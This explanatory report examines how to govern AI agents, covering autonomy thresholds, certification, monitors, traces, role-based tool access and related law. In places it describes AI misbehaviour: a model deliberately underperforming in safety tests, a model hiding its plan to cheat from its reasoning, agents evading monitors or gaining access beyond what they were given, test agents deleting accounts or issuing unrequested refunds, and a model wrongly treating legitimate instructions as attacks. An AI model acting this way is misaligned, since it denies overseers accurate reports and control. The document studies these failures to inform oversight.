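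OpenAI suggests setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without moving it closer to the threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

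### Rules based on autonomy

A capability threshold starts from what a model can do and requires safeguards to match. The "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose work the other way round, by fixing the highest level of autonomy, on their scale of five user roles, at which a particular agent may run. The process has four steps:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at level 3, say, and no higher. The body could be a government agency, a non-profit such as METR or a company.
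2. The body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent behaves as claimed, the body issues a certificate, which other developers and agents can read. If it doesn't, the developer revises the agent or the case.
4. The certificate lapses if the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment changes in a way that could alter its behaviour. The developer must then apply again, though a minor update might get a quicker review.

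For example, an agent given a new tool for changing a database may face decisions that call for approval and that the original tests never covered. It therefore makes sense for the certificate to lapse after such a change, but repeated certification could be expensive because developers constantly change prompts and tools. Someone would have to decide which changes are minor, creating another cut-off.

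Certifying agents individually would also not reveal whether two agents approve each other's actions. The editor and analyst described earlier could each hold a valid level 4 certificate even though no person approved anything they did, so the outside body would need to certify them as a pair.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the same five levels of autonomy as one part of a broader scheme for companies. A company scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how many systems the agent can reach, whether its actions can be undone and how sensitive its data are. The scores determine the agent's tier, and each tier has its own controls.

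| Tier | Rule | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, audit logs, basic human oversight |
| 2, medium risk | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Limits on behaviour, an off-switch, closer monitoring |
| 3, high risk | Any dimension scores 3, or autonomy is at level 5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

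A single high score puts an agent in tier 3, the top tier, so that eleven harmless properties can't offset one dangerous one. An agent that advises doctors might average only 1.42, but if it reads patients' records, it scores 3 for data sensitivity and goes into tier 3. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this rule is too strict and could discourage useful tools. They reply that finding a serious risk early helps developers build protection against it.

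The average can't help to separate tiers 1 and 2, although they also say it does. An agent that scores 1 on everything has an average of 1, and any agent with a higher score on anything is already in tier 2 or 3. The highest score and the autonomy level alone determine the tier.

The worked examples show how much an agent's tier depends on who scores it. Liu and colleagues expect a simple code-completion tool to be in tier 1, but their own scores put it in tier 2, and none of their seven examples is in tier 1. They also put a typical agent for purchases and payments in tier 2, after giving it a 1 for the actions it may take. Their rubric reserves a 1 for agents that only read or advise and assigns a 3 to agents with full authority to carry out transactions, so a payment agent with that authority would belong in tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same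 agent differently.

### Errors near a cut-off

A test can go wrong in two ways near a cut-off. In a false pass, a system that has reached a dangerous level is rated below it and so goes without the safeguards. In a false alarm, a system that hasn't reached the level gets the safeguards anyway.

A safety margin reduces false passes by triggering safeguards below the level that people consider dangerous. Suppose models become dangerous at a true score of 70 on some test, and measured scores follow a bell curve around the true score with a standard deviation of 4. The table compares a trigger at 70 with one at 62.

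| | Trigger at 70 | Trigger at 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model with a true score of 72: chance of a false pass | 31% | 0.6% |
| Harmless model with a true score of 64: chance of a false alarm | 7% | 69% |

The margin nearly eliminates false passes but makes false alarms ten times as likely. It is worth having if a false pass could lead to a major attack while a false alarm causes a few weeks' delay. But a developer that sets its own margin will tend to make it too small, because the developer bears the burden of most false alarms, while the harm from a false pass could fall on the public.

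OpenAI applied a margin to Astra by tightening security before it could show that the model was Critical for cybersecurity. In August it had concluded only that it "cannot rule out" that level, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. If the company had waited for that evidence, it would have worked on Astra under weaker security for another 25 days.

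OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes the same practice. It also explains why some tests are better at ruling a level out than at confirming it. A model that can't find a simple flaw in a program surely can't break into a well-defended network, but a model that finds the flaw may still be far from able to break in.

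The margin in the table would be large enough only if tests were as likely to overestimate a model's ability as to underestimate it. Tests of AI systems more often underestimate it, because testers may not have found the best way to use the model. The prompt change that let ministral-3:8b pass AgentFloor's purchasing task is an example. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also considers that a model might deliberately do badly in a safety test, in which case testers would have to find a way around this or assume a cautiously high score.

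Errors are especially hard to avoid when judging whether Anthropic has passed its twofold threshold. METR's November estimates imply an AI speed-up of about 1.7 times, just below the threshold, but they are so uncertain that the company might have been well below or well past it.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has admitted that it did not always notice a significant acceleration straight away and might miss one again. Declaring the threshold met on the basis of future models acts as a safety margin by giving the company time to prepare, but its value depends on what Anthropic does differently before those models arrive.

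Another way to avoid errors at a cut-off is to require the safeguard at every level. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI concedes that AI developers can't yet make one as rigorous. A model that scores 69 would need the same documents as one that scores 71, and the only remaining cut-off would be the one that determines which runs count as frontier.

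## How transparency, auditability and alignment are built in

The safeguards that a threshold requires can be built into the model's training, the scaffold or an institution that checks the agent from outside. Most of them serve transparency, auditability or alignment. An agent is transparent if the people it affects and the people responsible for it know what it is, how it works and what it does. It is auditable if it leaves records that let an independent party check what it did and why. It is aligned to the degree that it pursues what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set.

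### One refund, three problems

Suppose a customer-service agent pays a customer $500 after an outage. Any of the three properties could be missing.

- The payment is logged but unexplained. The log gives the time, the customer's number and the amount. An auditor can confirm that the agent made the payment, but not which rule it applied or what it had read beforehand.
- The payment is explained but unverifiable. The agent writes to a manager that the outage policy entitled the customer to $500. The company has kept neither the agent's tool calls nor the policy as it stood that day, so nobody can check the explanation.
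- The payment is fully recorded but unwanted. The records show that the customer asked for $1,200, that the agent could pay no more than $500, and that it should have passed the request to a person. Instead it paid $500, which the customer had never agreed to accept.

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested their own system in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In nine of 60 trials, the agent made a partial refund that nobody had asked for. Complete records help a company find such a payment and perhaps recover it, but they don't make the agent less likely to make one. An agent can also do exactly what its users want but keep no records, which leaves the company with no evidence to show a customer who complains.

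### Where a safeguard sits

The company could apply its $500 limit in three places. In training, the model's developer can reward the model for keeping to limits of this kind. The model carries that tendency into every scaffold, including ones its developer has never seen, but a tendency sometimes fails. In the scaffold, a few lines of code can reject any refund above $500, whatever the model requests. The code covers only the payments that pass through it, and whoever runs the scaffold can switch it off. Outside the agent, an auditor or regulator can compare the payments with the limit. This check doesn't rely on the company's word, but it usually comes after the money has gone, and it needs records that the scaffold has to keep. (The autonomy certificates described earlier are an outside check that comes before the agent starts work.)

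Few companies control all three places. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so most companies that sell agents can change the scaffold but not the model's training. Control can be divided further when customers assemble their own agents, as customers of the software company HubSpot do from its templates. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model.

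### Action logs and traces

A log lists events, while a trace connects them so that a reader can follow one task from request to outcome. A useful trace of the refund would contain the customer's message, the versions of the model and prompt, each tool call with its result, and any approval, including whether a person or another agent gave it. The editor and analyst in the earlier example left a log full of approvals, and an auditor could have spotted the problem only if each entry identified the approver as an agent.

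A trace does not prevent any action by itself, and it omits anything that happens outside the tools the scaffold records. If the agent starts a script that later makes payments, the trace may contain only the command that started the script. A trace is also weak evidence if the agent or its developer could have altered it. Naik and colleagues, whose AgentStripes scale grades how well developers have engineered an agent, therefore accept a developer's traces only if they match the exact version being assessed. Where possible, the assessor also reruns a random sample of the tests.

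Using several agents makes a task harder to trace because each agent works in its own session and an auditor has to join the records. To avoid this, Stettler and colleagues keep the whole task in one conversation, and they log each new role the agent takes on.

Ten of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index provide detailed traces along with the model's reasoning. Six provide a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool calls. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether a customer can inspect individual runs.

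### Agent identifiers

An identifier lets a website or another agent recognise who is making a request. The simplest is the user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, but any program can copy it. A published list of network addresses makes impersonation harder, because a website can check that a request came from a listed address. Seven of the 30 agents have both a stable string and published addresses. Six use strings like Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's.

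ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 to sign its requests. OpenAI attaches a code to each request that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the website checks the code with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that the request came from OpenAI's agent, but not who the user is, whether the user wanted the action or whether the action is harmless. In the editor's and analyst's cases, each company could have used a signature to learn whose agent it was dealing with, but not whether a person had approved the purchase.

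Identifiers work only if agents use them consistently, and developers may have reason not to, because websites can block agents they recognise. Perplexity publishes identifiers for its software, but the internet company Cloudflare documented Perplexity crawlers that got round websites' blocks by using generic ones. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is doing what a human assistant would do.

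A person talking to an agent may also want to know that it isn't human. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation of whether 21 of the 30 agents disclose this by default. They conclude that most agents do not disclose that they are AI, but their method doesn't fully support this, because they read public documents and did not test the agents. Some of the 21 may identify themselves as AI even though no public document mentions it. Business platforms generally leave it to the customer to tell people.

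### Disclosure documents

A system card is a developer's description of a system's abilities, risks and testing. Seven of the 30 agents come from companies that publish such cards, but only four have a card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The others rely on cards for the underlying model. A model's card covers only part of what a buyer needs to know, because tools, memory and permissions come from the scaffold. A model that refuses to write a harmful email in a chat might still send one if it finds the instruction on a web page while working through a long task.

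The index has eight fields on safety for each agent, such as whether an outside party has tested it. Of the 240 entries, 135 are empty because Staufer and colleagues found no public information. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The researchers found outside testing for three agents, results from developers' own safety tests for five, and published scores on capability benchmarks for nine.

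Disclosure doesn't rise with autonomy across the three types of agent:

| Type of agent | Usual autonomy, by Feng and colleagues' user roles | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools (12) | Levels 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents (5) | Levels 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents (13) | Often levels 3 to 5 once running | 66% |

The type of company probably explains much of this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make several of the chat assistants and publish more about safety than most companies. The comparison also includes only five browser agents. Still, a user who chooses an agent because it needs little supervision will often find less evidence that it is safe to run unsupervised. For example, Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet, which runs at levels 4 to 5.

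The index depends on what companies choose to publish. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Published documents can also be too vague to check. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tried to break into its agents but gives no methods or results.

Buyers can ask vendors for more information than the public gets, and Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) recommend that they require traces and evaluation reports instead of accepting a vendor's assurances. Their paper, *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, describes how a global bank compared ten agent platforms. A panel watched the vendors' demonstrations and scored each platform on nine qualities. One of the two lowest-scoring qualities was explainability and evaluation, meaning the tools for monitoring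 an agent and explaining its behaviour to an auditor. The scores for nearly all the qualities rose and fell together, even for qualities as unrelated as memory and support for technical standards. Ali and colleagues think the panel was largely scoring the overall impression each demonstration made.

Outside institutions can sometimes see what a company won't publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to point out which of its conclusions rest on this private evidence, so that readers know where they are relying on its judgement, though they still can't check it.

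### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, so a person or a monitor can read it and may catch a bad plan before the agent carries it out. If the refund agent wrote "the customer wants $1,200, which is over my limit, but $500 might end the conversation", a reader would understand the unwanted payment better than they would from a log of tool calls.

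An agent's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its action. For example, an agent might write that it issued a refund because the policy allowed it, when it actually refunds almost anyone who sounds angry. An auditor could test the explanation by rerunning the same request in a calmer tone. If the agent then refuses the refund, though the policy and the facts are the same, its explanation was at best incomplete. To run this kind of test, auditors need a copy of the agent and its working environment as well as the stored reasoning.

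Training can also make reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the plan and still cheat. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. A developer that relies on readable reasoning as a safeguard therefore has to recheck it for each new model, and needs other safeguards in case it stops working.

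### Monitors that check actions

A monitor is software that examines an agent's actions and can block them or alert a person. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint. A monitor checks every action on that platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

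The block rate doesn't tell us the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through. Consider two imaginary monitors that each examine a billion actions and block 21,000 of them:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 99% |

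A and B both have almost exactly the block rate that Anthropic reports, but A stops nearly all harmful actions and B stops almost none of them. A change in the rate is equally ambiguous. The rate could fall because the agents behave better or because they have found actions that the monitor doesn't recognise.

To estimate a monitor's miss rate, a company needs to know about harmful actions that the monitor didn't block. It can check a random sample of allowed actions, but this takes a lot of work when harm is rare. About one in every 10,000 actions that Monitor B allows is harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including a harmful one. An easier way is to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. This works only for the kinds of harm that the testers think of, and an agent trying to avoid the monitor might act less obviously than the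 testers did.

Anthropic runs a second system that examines records after the agents have acted. It can catch misbehaviour that builds up gradually or across several agents, which a check on single actions might miss. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the most serious cases. Their reviews can reveal false alarms, but not misbehaviour in transcripts the system didn't flag.

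### Tool access limited by role

A scaffold can also limit which tools an agent may use. Stettler and colleagues, who work for a company called Skilder, tested its version of this in a simulated customer-service department:

1. When a session begins, the software fixes which roles the agent may take on, such as first-line support or billing.
2. The agent sees a short list of those roles but none of their tools.
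3. It chooses a role and receives instructions and tools for it.
4. When it requests a tool, the software runs the tool only if it belongs to a role the agent has taken on. The software also enforces limits such as the $500 maximum for a refund.
5. If the task moves to another subject, the agent can take on a second role from the list.

They compared this with two alternatives. In one, the agent had every tool from the start. In the other, a coordinating agent passed the work to specialist agents, each with its own tools. They tested six models on thirteen scenarios under each arrangement. The table gives the share of trials passed.

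| Scenarios | All tools available | Specialist agents | Access by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden or risky requests (4) | 31.3% | 96.7% | 90.4% |
| Following a refund policy (3) | 68.9% | 33.3% | 68.9% |
| Tasks that need two roles (2) | 75.0% | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary support work (4) | 95.4% | 87.9% | 82.5% |

The first row makes the agents with every tool look worse than they behaved. In one scenario, a user falsely claims to have a manager's permission and tells the agent to delete accounts. These agents failed automatically, even if they refused, because they had access to the deletion tool. Counting only behaviour raises their overall result on risky requests from 31 to 46 per cent. However, they did delete the accounts in 23 of 60 trials.

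Specialist agents did best on risky requests, but the 96.7 per cent figure comes from a version with a rule that also limited which specialists the coordinator could consult. Without that rule, the coordinator consulted the administrator agent in half of the deletion trials, and three of those ended in deletions. Both successful arrangements therefore made the deletion tool inaccessible.

In the over-limit refund scenario, no refund above $500 went through in 60 trials with role-based access. Such controls leave smaller refunds to the model's judgment, and the agents still mishandled twelve of the trials, nine of them by paying out money within the limit. An agent tried to exceed the limit only once, so the trials barely tested it. This lack of testing matters less than it would for a trained tendency, since fixed code should give the same answer every time.

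Stettler and colleagues also tested a rule about the order of steps. The company's policy allowed a refund only after the customer had declined an extension and then a credit. Agents that had only the written policy refunded customers too early in 9 of 30 trials with all tools available, 18 with specialists and 5 with access by role. Adding code that enforced the order reduced this to zero, both with all tools available and with access by role. With the code added, agents completed the task in 27 of 30 trials when they had all the tools and in 24 when they had access by role.

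Access by role made ordinary work harder for some models. Most of the drop in passed trials came from Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, which often failed to choose a role and then call its tools. The other four models passed 157 of 160 ordinary trials, compared with 159 when they had every tool. With a catalogue of 225 tools, access by role cut the tokens needed to look up one customer from about 51,000 to 9,000, because the model did not have to read a description of every tool.

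The experiment used a simulation of Skilder's product, and Stettler and colleagues reran three scenarios after changing their setup or scoring. A company should therefore rely more on the general result than on the exact percentages. Code can reliably block a forbidden tool or amount but can't make an agent use permitted tools well.

### Training for intended behaviour

Developers train a model to behave as intended by having people or other models rate samples of its behaviour, then adjusting it to make highly rated behaviour more likely. This training can cover situations nobody has written a rule for, but it leaves no record of why the model behaved well in a particular case, and good behaviour in one situation doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another.

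In another of Stettler and colleagues' scenarios, a security manager asks for a fraud check, an email to the customer under suspicion and an export of the customer's personal data. The request sounds professional, but the last two steps break company rules. Claude Opus 4.7 handled it correctly in all ten trials, even with every tool available, while the other five models together did so in 2 of 50. On the over-limit refund, however, no model with every tool available, including Opus 4.7, passed more than two of its ten trials.

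Some of these failures may reflect missing information rather than bad intentions or poor training. The agents with every tool had only hints about the company's rules, and an agent can't deliberately follow a rule it doesn't know. A developer can train a model to follow company policies in general, but the company has to supply the policy. Training can also make a model too suspicious. In three of ten ordinary refund trials with role-based access, Opus 4.7 treated the company's legitimate instructions as an attack.

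Alignment tests, like measurements of a monitor's miss rate, cover only the situations that testers create. This limit applies to the reductions in deception and flattery that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported.

### Grading what developers have built

AgentStripes, the maturity scale from 0 to 7 stripes introduced earlier, covers many of these mechanisms among its 40 properties. Assessors rate each property from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and separately grade the evidence, which determines how much credit the rating earns:

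credit for a property = (rating ÷ 3) × credit for the evidence

A description in the documentation gets an evidence credit of 0.5, code generally 0.7, the developer's own test runs 0.85 and independent testing 1. An approval step rated 3 that appears only in the documentation therefore scores 0.5, slightly more than a step rated 2 that an assessor has found in the code (0.47). The scale gives more weight to properties whose absence could do more harm, converts the total to a score out of 100 and adds a stripe for every 12.5 points.

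Three sets of minimum requirements can then lower the result:

| Stripes | What the release must show |
|---|---|
| 1 | A stated purpose, instructions that let others run it, clear descriptions of its tools, and no exposed passwords or keys |
| 2 | Adequate safeguards, including limits on runs, control of consequential actions and isolation of any code the agent runs |
| 3 and 4 | The developer's own runs demonstrate the main safeguards |
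| 5 and 6 | Tests that anyone can rerun, or the assessor's own tests, demonstrate them |
| 7 | Tests independent of both the developer and the assessor demonstrate them |

A score of 51 points would earn an agent four stripes, but it gets only two if the evidence for its safeguards comes from reading code. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a similar cap so that a good average can't hide a serious governance failure.

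Naik and colleagues assessed 30 public repositories. Of these, 17 reached one stripe, one reached two, and 12 were undecided, nine of them between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. The most common weaknesses were running code without adequate isolation (16 repositories) and taking consequential actions without adequate control (15). Three frameworks for building agents each fell short on only one safeguard, which the framework supplied but left off by default. The safeguard was an approval step in one framework, a limit on steps in another and code isolation in the third.

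The levels depended heavily on which files the language-model judges saw, typically 11 from a folder of more than 100, which is why 12 results were undecided. When new judges saw the same files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when most of the files changed, only 11 of 22 did, which is no better than chance given how common each level was. The judges also changed in the second comparison, so the files may not explain all of the difference. But in eight other cases with new judges and the same files, every level stayed the same, so the choice of files was probably the main cause.

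A high level would not guarantee that an agent is auditable. Being able to inspect a run afterwards is one of the 40 properties, but it isn't a minimum requirement. Under the published weights, a release that got no marks for this property and full marks for the rest would still score about 97, enough for seven stripes.

Nobody has yet validated the levels. Naik and colleagues propose to do so by attacking agents with similar scores and counting how often they break the rules. If the levels are valid, agents that fail the minimum safety requirements will break the rules more often than agents that pass.

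## Should governance be built in as capability grows?

A company can add an action log or a refund limit to an agent at any time, or never. The case for building such safeguards in from the start, and for requiring more of them as agents become more capable, has four premises:

1. More capable agents can do more harm when they make mistakes or when somebody misuses them.
2. Safeguards cost more, or work less well, if developers add them late.
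3. The safeguards keep working as agents become more capable.
4. An agent's capability level is a good trigger for requiring them.

The conclusion is that developers should build transparency, auditability and alignment mechanisms into their agents, and should be required to strengthen them at each higher capability level. This conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, if the safeguards stopped working on very capable agents, requiring them would mostly add paperwork.

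### Can more capable agents do more harm?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agent that can't reliably connect two tool calls could not have done that. Reid and colleagues also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that agents' failures pose a distinctive risk because people have fewer chances to step in.

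However, more capable agents also make fewer mistakes. Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the readiness score he proposes, tested agents of three capability levels on health care and finance tasks and found that greater capability improved their behaviour. His score blocks the release of an agent that isn't capable enough for the risks of its job.

A more reliable agent can still cause more harm if people give it more important work. Suppose a company's agent fails at 20 per cent of its jobs and each failure costs $100, an average loss of $20 a job. Its successor fails at only 2 per cent, so the company trusts it with jobs where a failure costs $10,000, and the average loss rises to $200 a job.

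Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that companies will hand over important work so carelessly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that an organisation will first want to see a system perform reliably at less critical work, where one without common sense would fail. This describes well how a bank adopts software, but such caution gives less protection against an agent that does damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened at Hugging Face. The premise holds if it is only that capable agents *can* do more harm, since how much they do depends largely on what people let them access.

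### Do late safeguards cost more or work less well?

Companies should clearly build in record-keeping as their agents become more capable. A company that starts logging tool calls in June can't use the log to find out why an agent paid a customer in May.

Limits on an agent's actions are easier to add late. Stettler and colleagues stopped the early refunds by adding code to their customer-service agents, and in some of the frameworks that Naik and colleagues assessed, a developer only had to turn on the missing safeguard. Changes to training are probably harder to make late. A developer whose model has learned to leave its real plans out of its written reasoning may have to retrain it without knowing whether that will work.

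Software security is the closest historical comparison, and it supports both sides. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, caused billions of dollars in damage on the early internet. Companies responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. These defences worked but came late, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that earlier government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

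Older industries followed a similar course. *AI as Normal Technology* lists steamboats, mining, meatpacking and garment factories as American industries in which firms competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. The rules ended this competition, but they came only after people had died.

None of these cases compares the cost of adding a safeguard early with the cost of adding the same one later. Except for records, which nobody can recreate later, the evidence for this premise is thin. The argument for acting early is strongest where the damage would be irreversible, because a safeguard added afterwards would be useless even if it cost little.

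A rule made early may also lock in the wrong design. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that such software contain a "backdoor" through which officials could read private messages. A backdoor in every product would also have given criminals something to look for. Courts and later administrations undid the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

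An early rule for agents could go wrong in the same way. If a law had required every agent to write out its reasoning, developers might have treated that as sufficient, and the safeguard would have weakened as models' reasoning became harder to monitor. A safer rule specifies the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require the company to keep records from which an outsider can reconstruct any payment.

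### Will the safeguards keep working?

Some safeguards depend on the agent's cooperation more than others. A refund limit in the scaffold's code applies regardless of what the agent writes, while written reasoning helps only if it reflects what drives the agent's actions. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that may not last, and that messages between agents could drift until people can no longer follow them.

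Even limits enforced in code can fail against an agent that is good at finding flaws in code. A limit on refunds doesn't help if the agent can get into the payment system by another route. Logs are also limited, because their volume grows with the number of agents but the number of people reading them does not. At Anthropic, people review only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its monitoring system flags.

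Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and argue that better AI also improves people's ability to detect it. Defenders also have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals and use several layers of defence. But those layers are less effective if they share a weakness, as an agent and a monitor built on the same model might.

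Nobody has shown that today's safeguards will work on much more capable agents, and tests on the current model can't show this. The case for building governance in as capability grows therefore depends on developers retesting each safeguard on every new model and not relying on any that has failed. Safeguards also depend less on the agent's good behaviour if developers keep logs where the agent can't change them and permissions where it can't extend them.

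### What should trigger a safeguard?

A rule could require safeguards based on what an agent can do, how little people supervise it, what it can access or where it works. Each trigger misses cases that another would catch.

| Trigger | When a rule might require outside testing | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent can find unknown flaws in software | A weak agent that can delete customers' accounts |
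| Autonomy | The agent acts without a person's approval | An agent whose user approves everything unread |
| Access | The agent can move money or change records | An agent that gains access nobody gave it |
| Setting | The agent deals with other organisations' agents | A dangerous agent used inside one company |

Access is the easiest to check, because a company can list an agent's permissions and an auditor can compare the list with the software. Capability is much harder to check, because tests often underestimate it and an agent with uneven abilities may have no single level. The setting affects which safeguards are possible. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can change every agent in its own system but has no such control over a supplier's agents, so it needs shared rules with the supplier.

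Capability has the important advantage that a developer can test for it before anyone gives the model tools or decides where to use it. It also matters most when other limits might fail. An agent that can break into well-protected systems may not stay within the access its owner gave it, so a rule based only on permissions would underestimate the danger.

The best trigger therefore depends on who has to act. Capability is a sensible trigger for a developer training a new model, because the model's eventual uses are unknown. For a company that deploys an agent, autonomy, access and setting are better indicators of the likely harm, and the company can observe all three. So the fourth premise is mostly wrong about the company, though it is right about the developer.

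### Should developers stop short of full autonomy?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk rises with the control people give up, and that developers should therefore not build agents at the top level of autonomy at all. Their scale has five levels, which depend on how much of a program the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
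2. The model chooses between paths that a person wrote.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to enter into it.
4. The model decides which steps to take, in what order and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent may create a security problem that its developers did not foresee.

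Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face judged how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that more autonomy could bring both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, and that it increased the risks to safety, privacy and security. They based these judgements on product descriptions, surveys, news reports and research. Their analysis explains why risk might rise with autonomy, but doesn't measure by how much.

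They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is good evidence for keeping a person in control, but that person needed a second source of information, which a researcher lacks when approving an agent's work after reading only the agent's summary.

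The main difficulty with the proposal is deciding which agents it covers. The scale puts any agent that writes and runs code at the top, including ordinary coding agents. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would allow a coding agent that works in a sealed environment. The second definition is more workable, but it makes the ban depend on how well the environment is sealed.

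In February 2025, "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" found "no clear benefit" in such agents. Later results make that claim harder to defend for agents that write and run their own code. In Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study, agents of this kind did better when they could plan their own work. But they worked within an environment that people had set up, so the study doesn't show a benefit from removing human limits. A ban on agents that can override those limits would not have hindered the research.

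The semi-autonomous agents that Mitchell and colleagues prefer are little safer if the people who approve their actions have stopped reading them.

### Could society defend itself instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the AI system. They think it is too hard to identify AI's risks before people use it, so they favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

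The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a criminal asks an agent to write a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password, the model may be unable to tell this from marketing, because the request doesn't state the criminal's purpose. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. A developer could give the model more information about its users to help it judge their intentions, but then the agent would hold private data that an attacker could steal. This conflicts with least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access it needs.

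Resilience protects less well against accidents inside a laboratory. If a research agent corrupts the data for the next model, email filters and banks will not detect the error. The laboratory needs its own records to find it and its own limits on what the agent may change.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's economic effects but not their view of its risks. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities even its developers don't expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting the leading models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download soon catch up. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict those models too, and perhaps the publication of research. A few months could still be valuable if hospitals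 and power companies used them to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help with this.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a slow start doesn't prove AI will resemble earlier technologies. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, because strong defences matter even more if AI is abnormal.

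The disagreement over built-in governance is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and they list auditing as common ground between the two camps. They disagree with the built-in approach mainly over alignment, which they consider useful but too fragile to be the main defence.

### What the law requires

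Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026 despite opposition from the Trump administration. The table compares the law with the European Union's AI Act and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | White House accord |
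|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models | Providers of general-purpose models | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Outside check | Independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | An external auditor of each company's choosing |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

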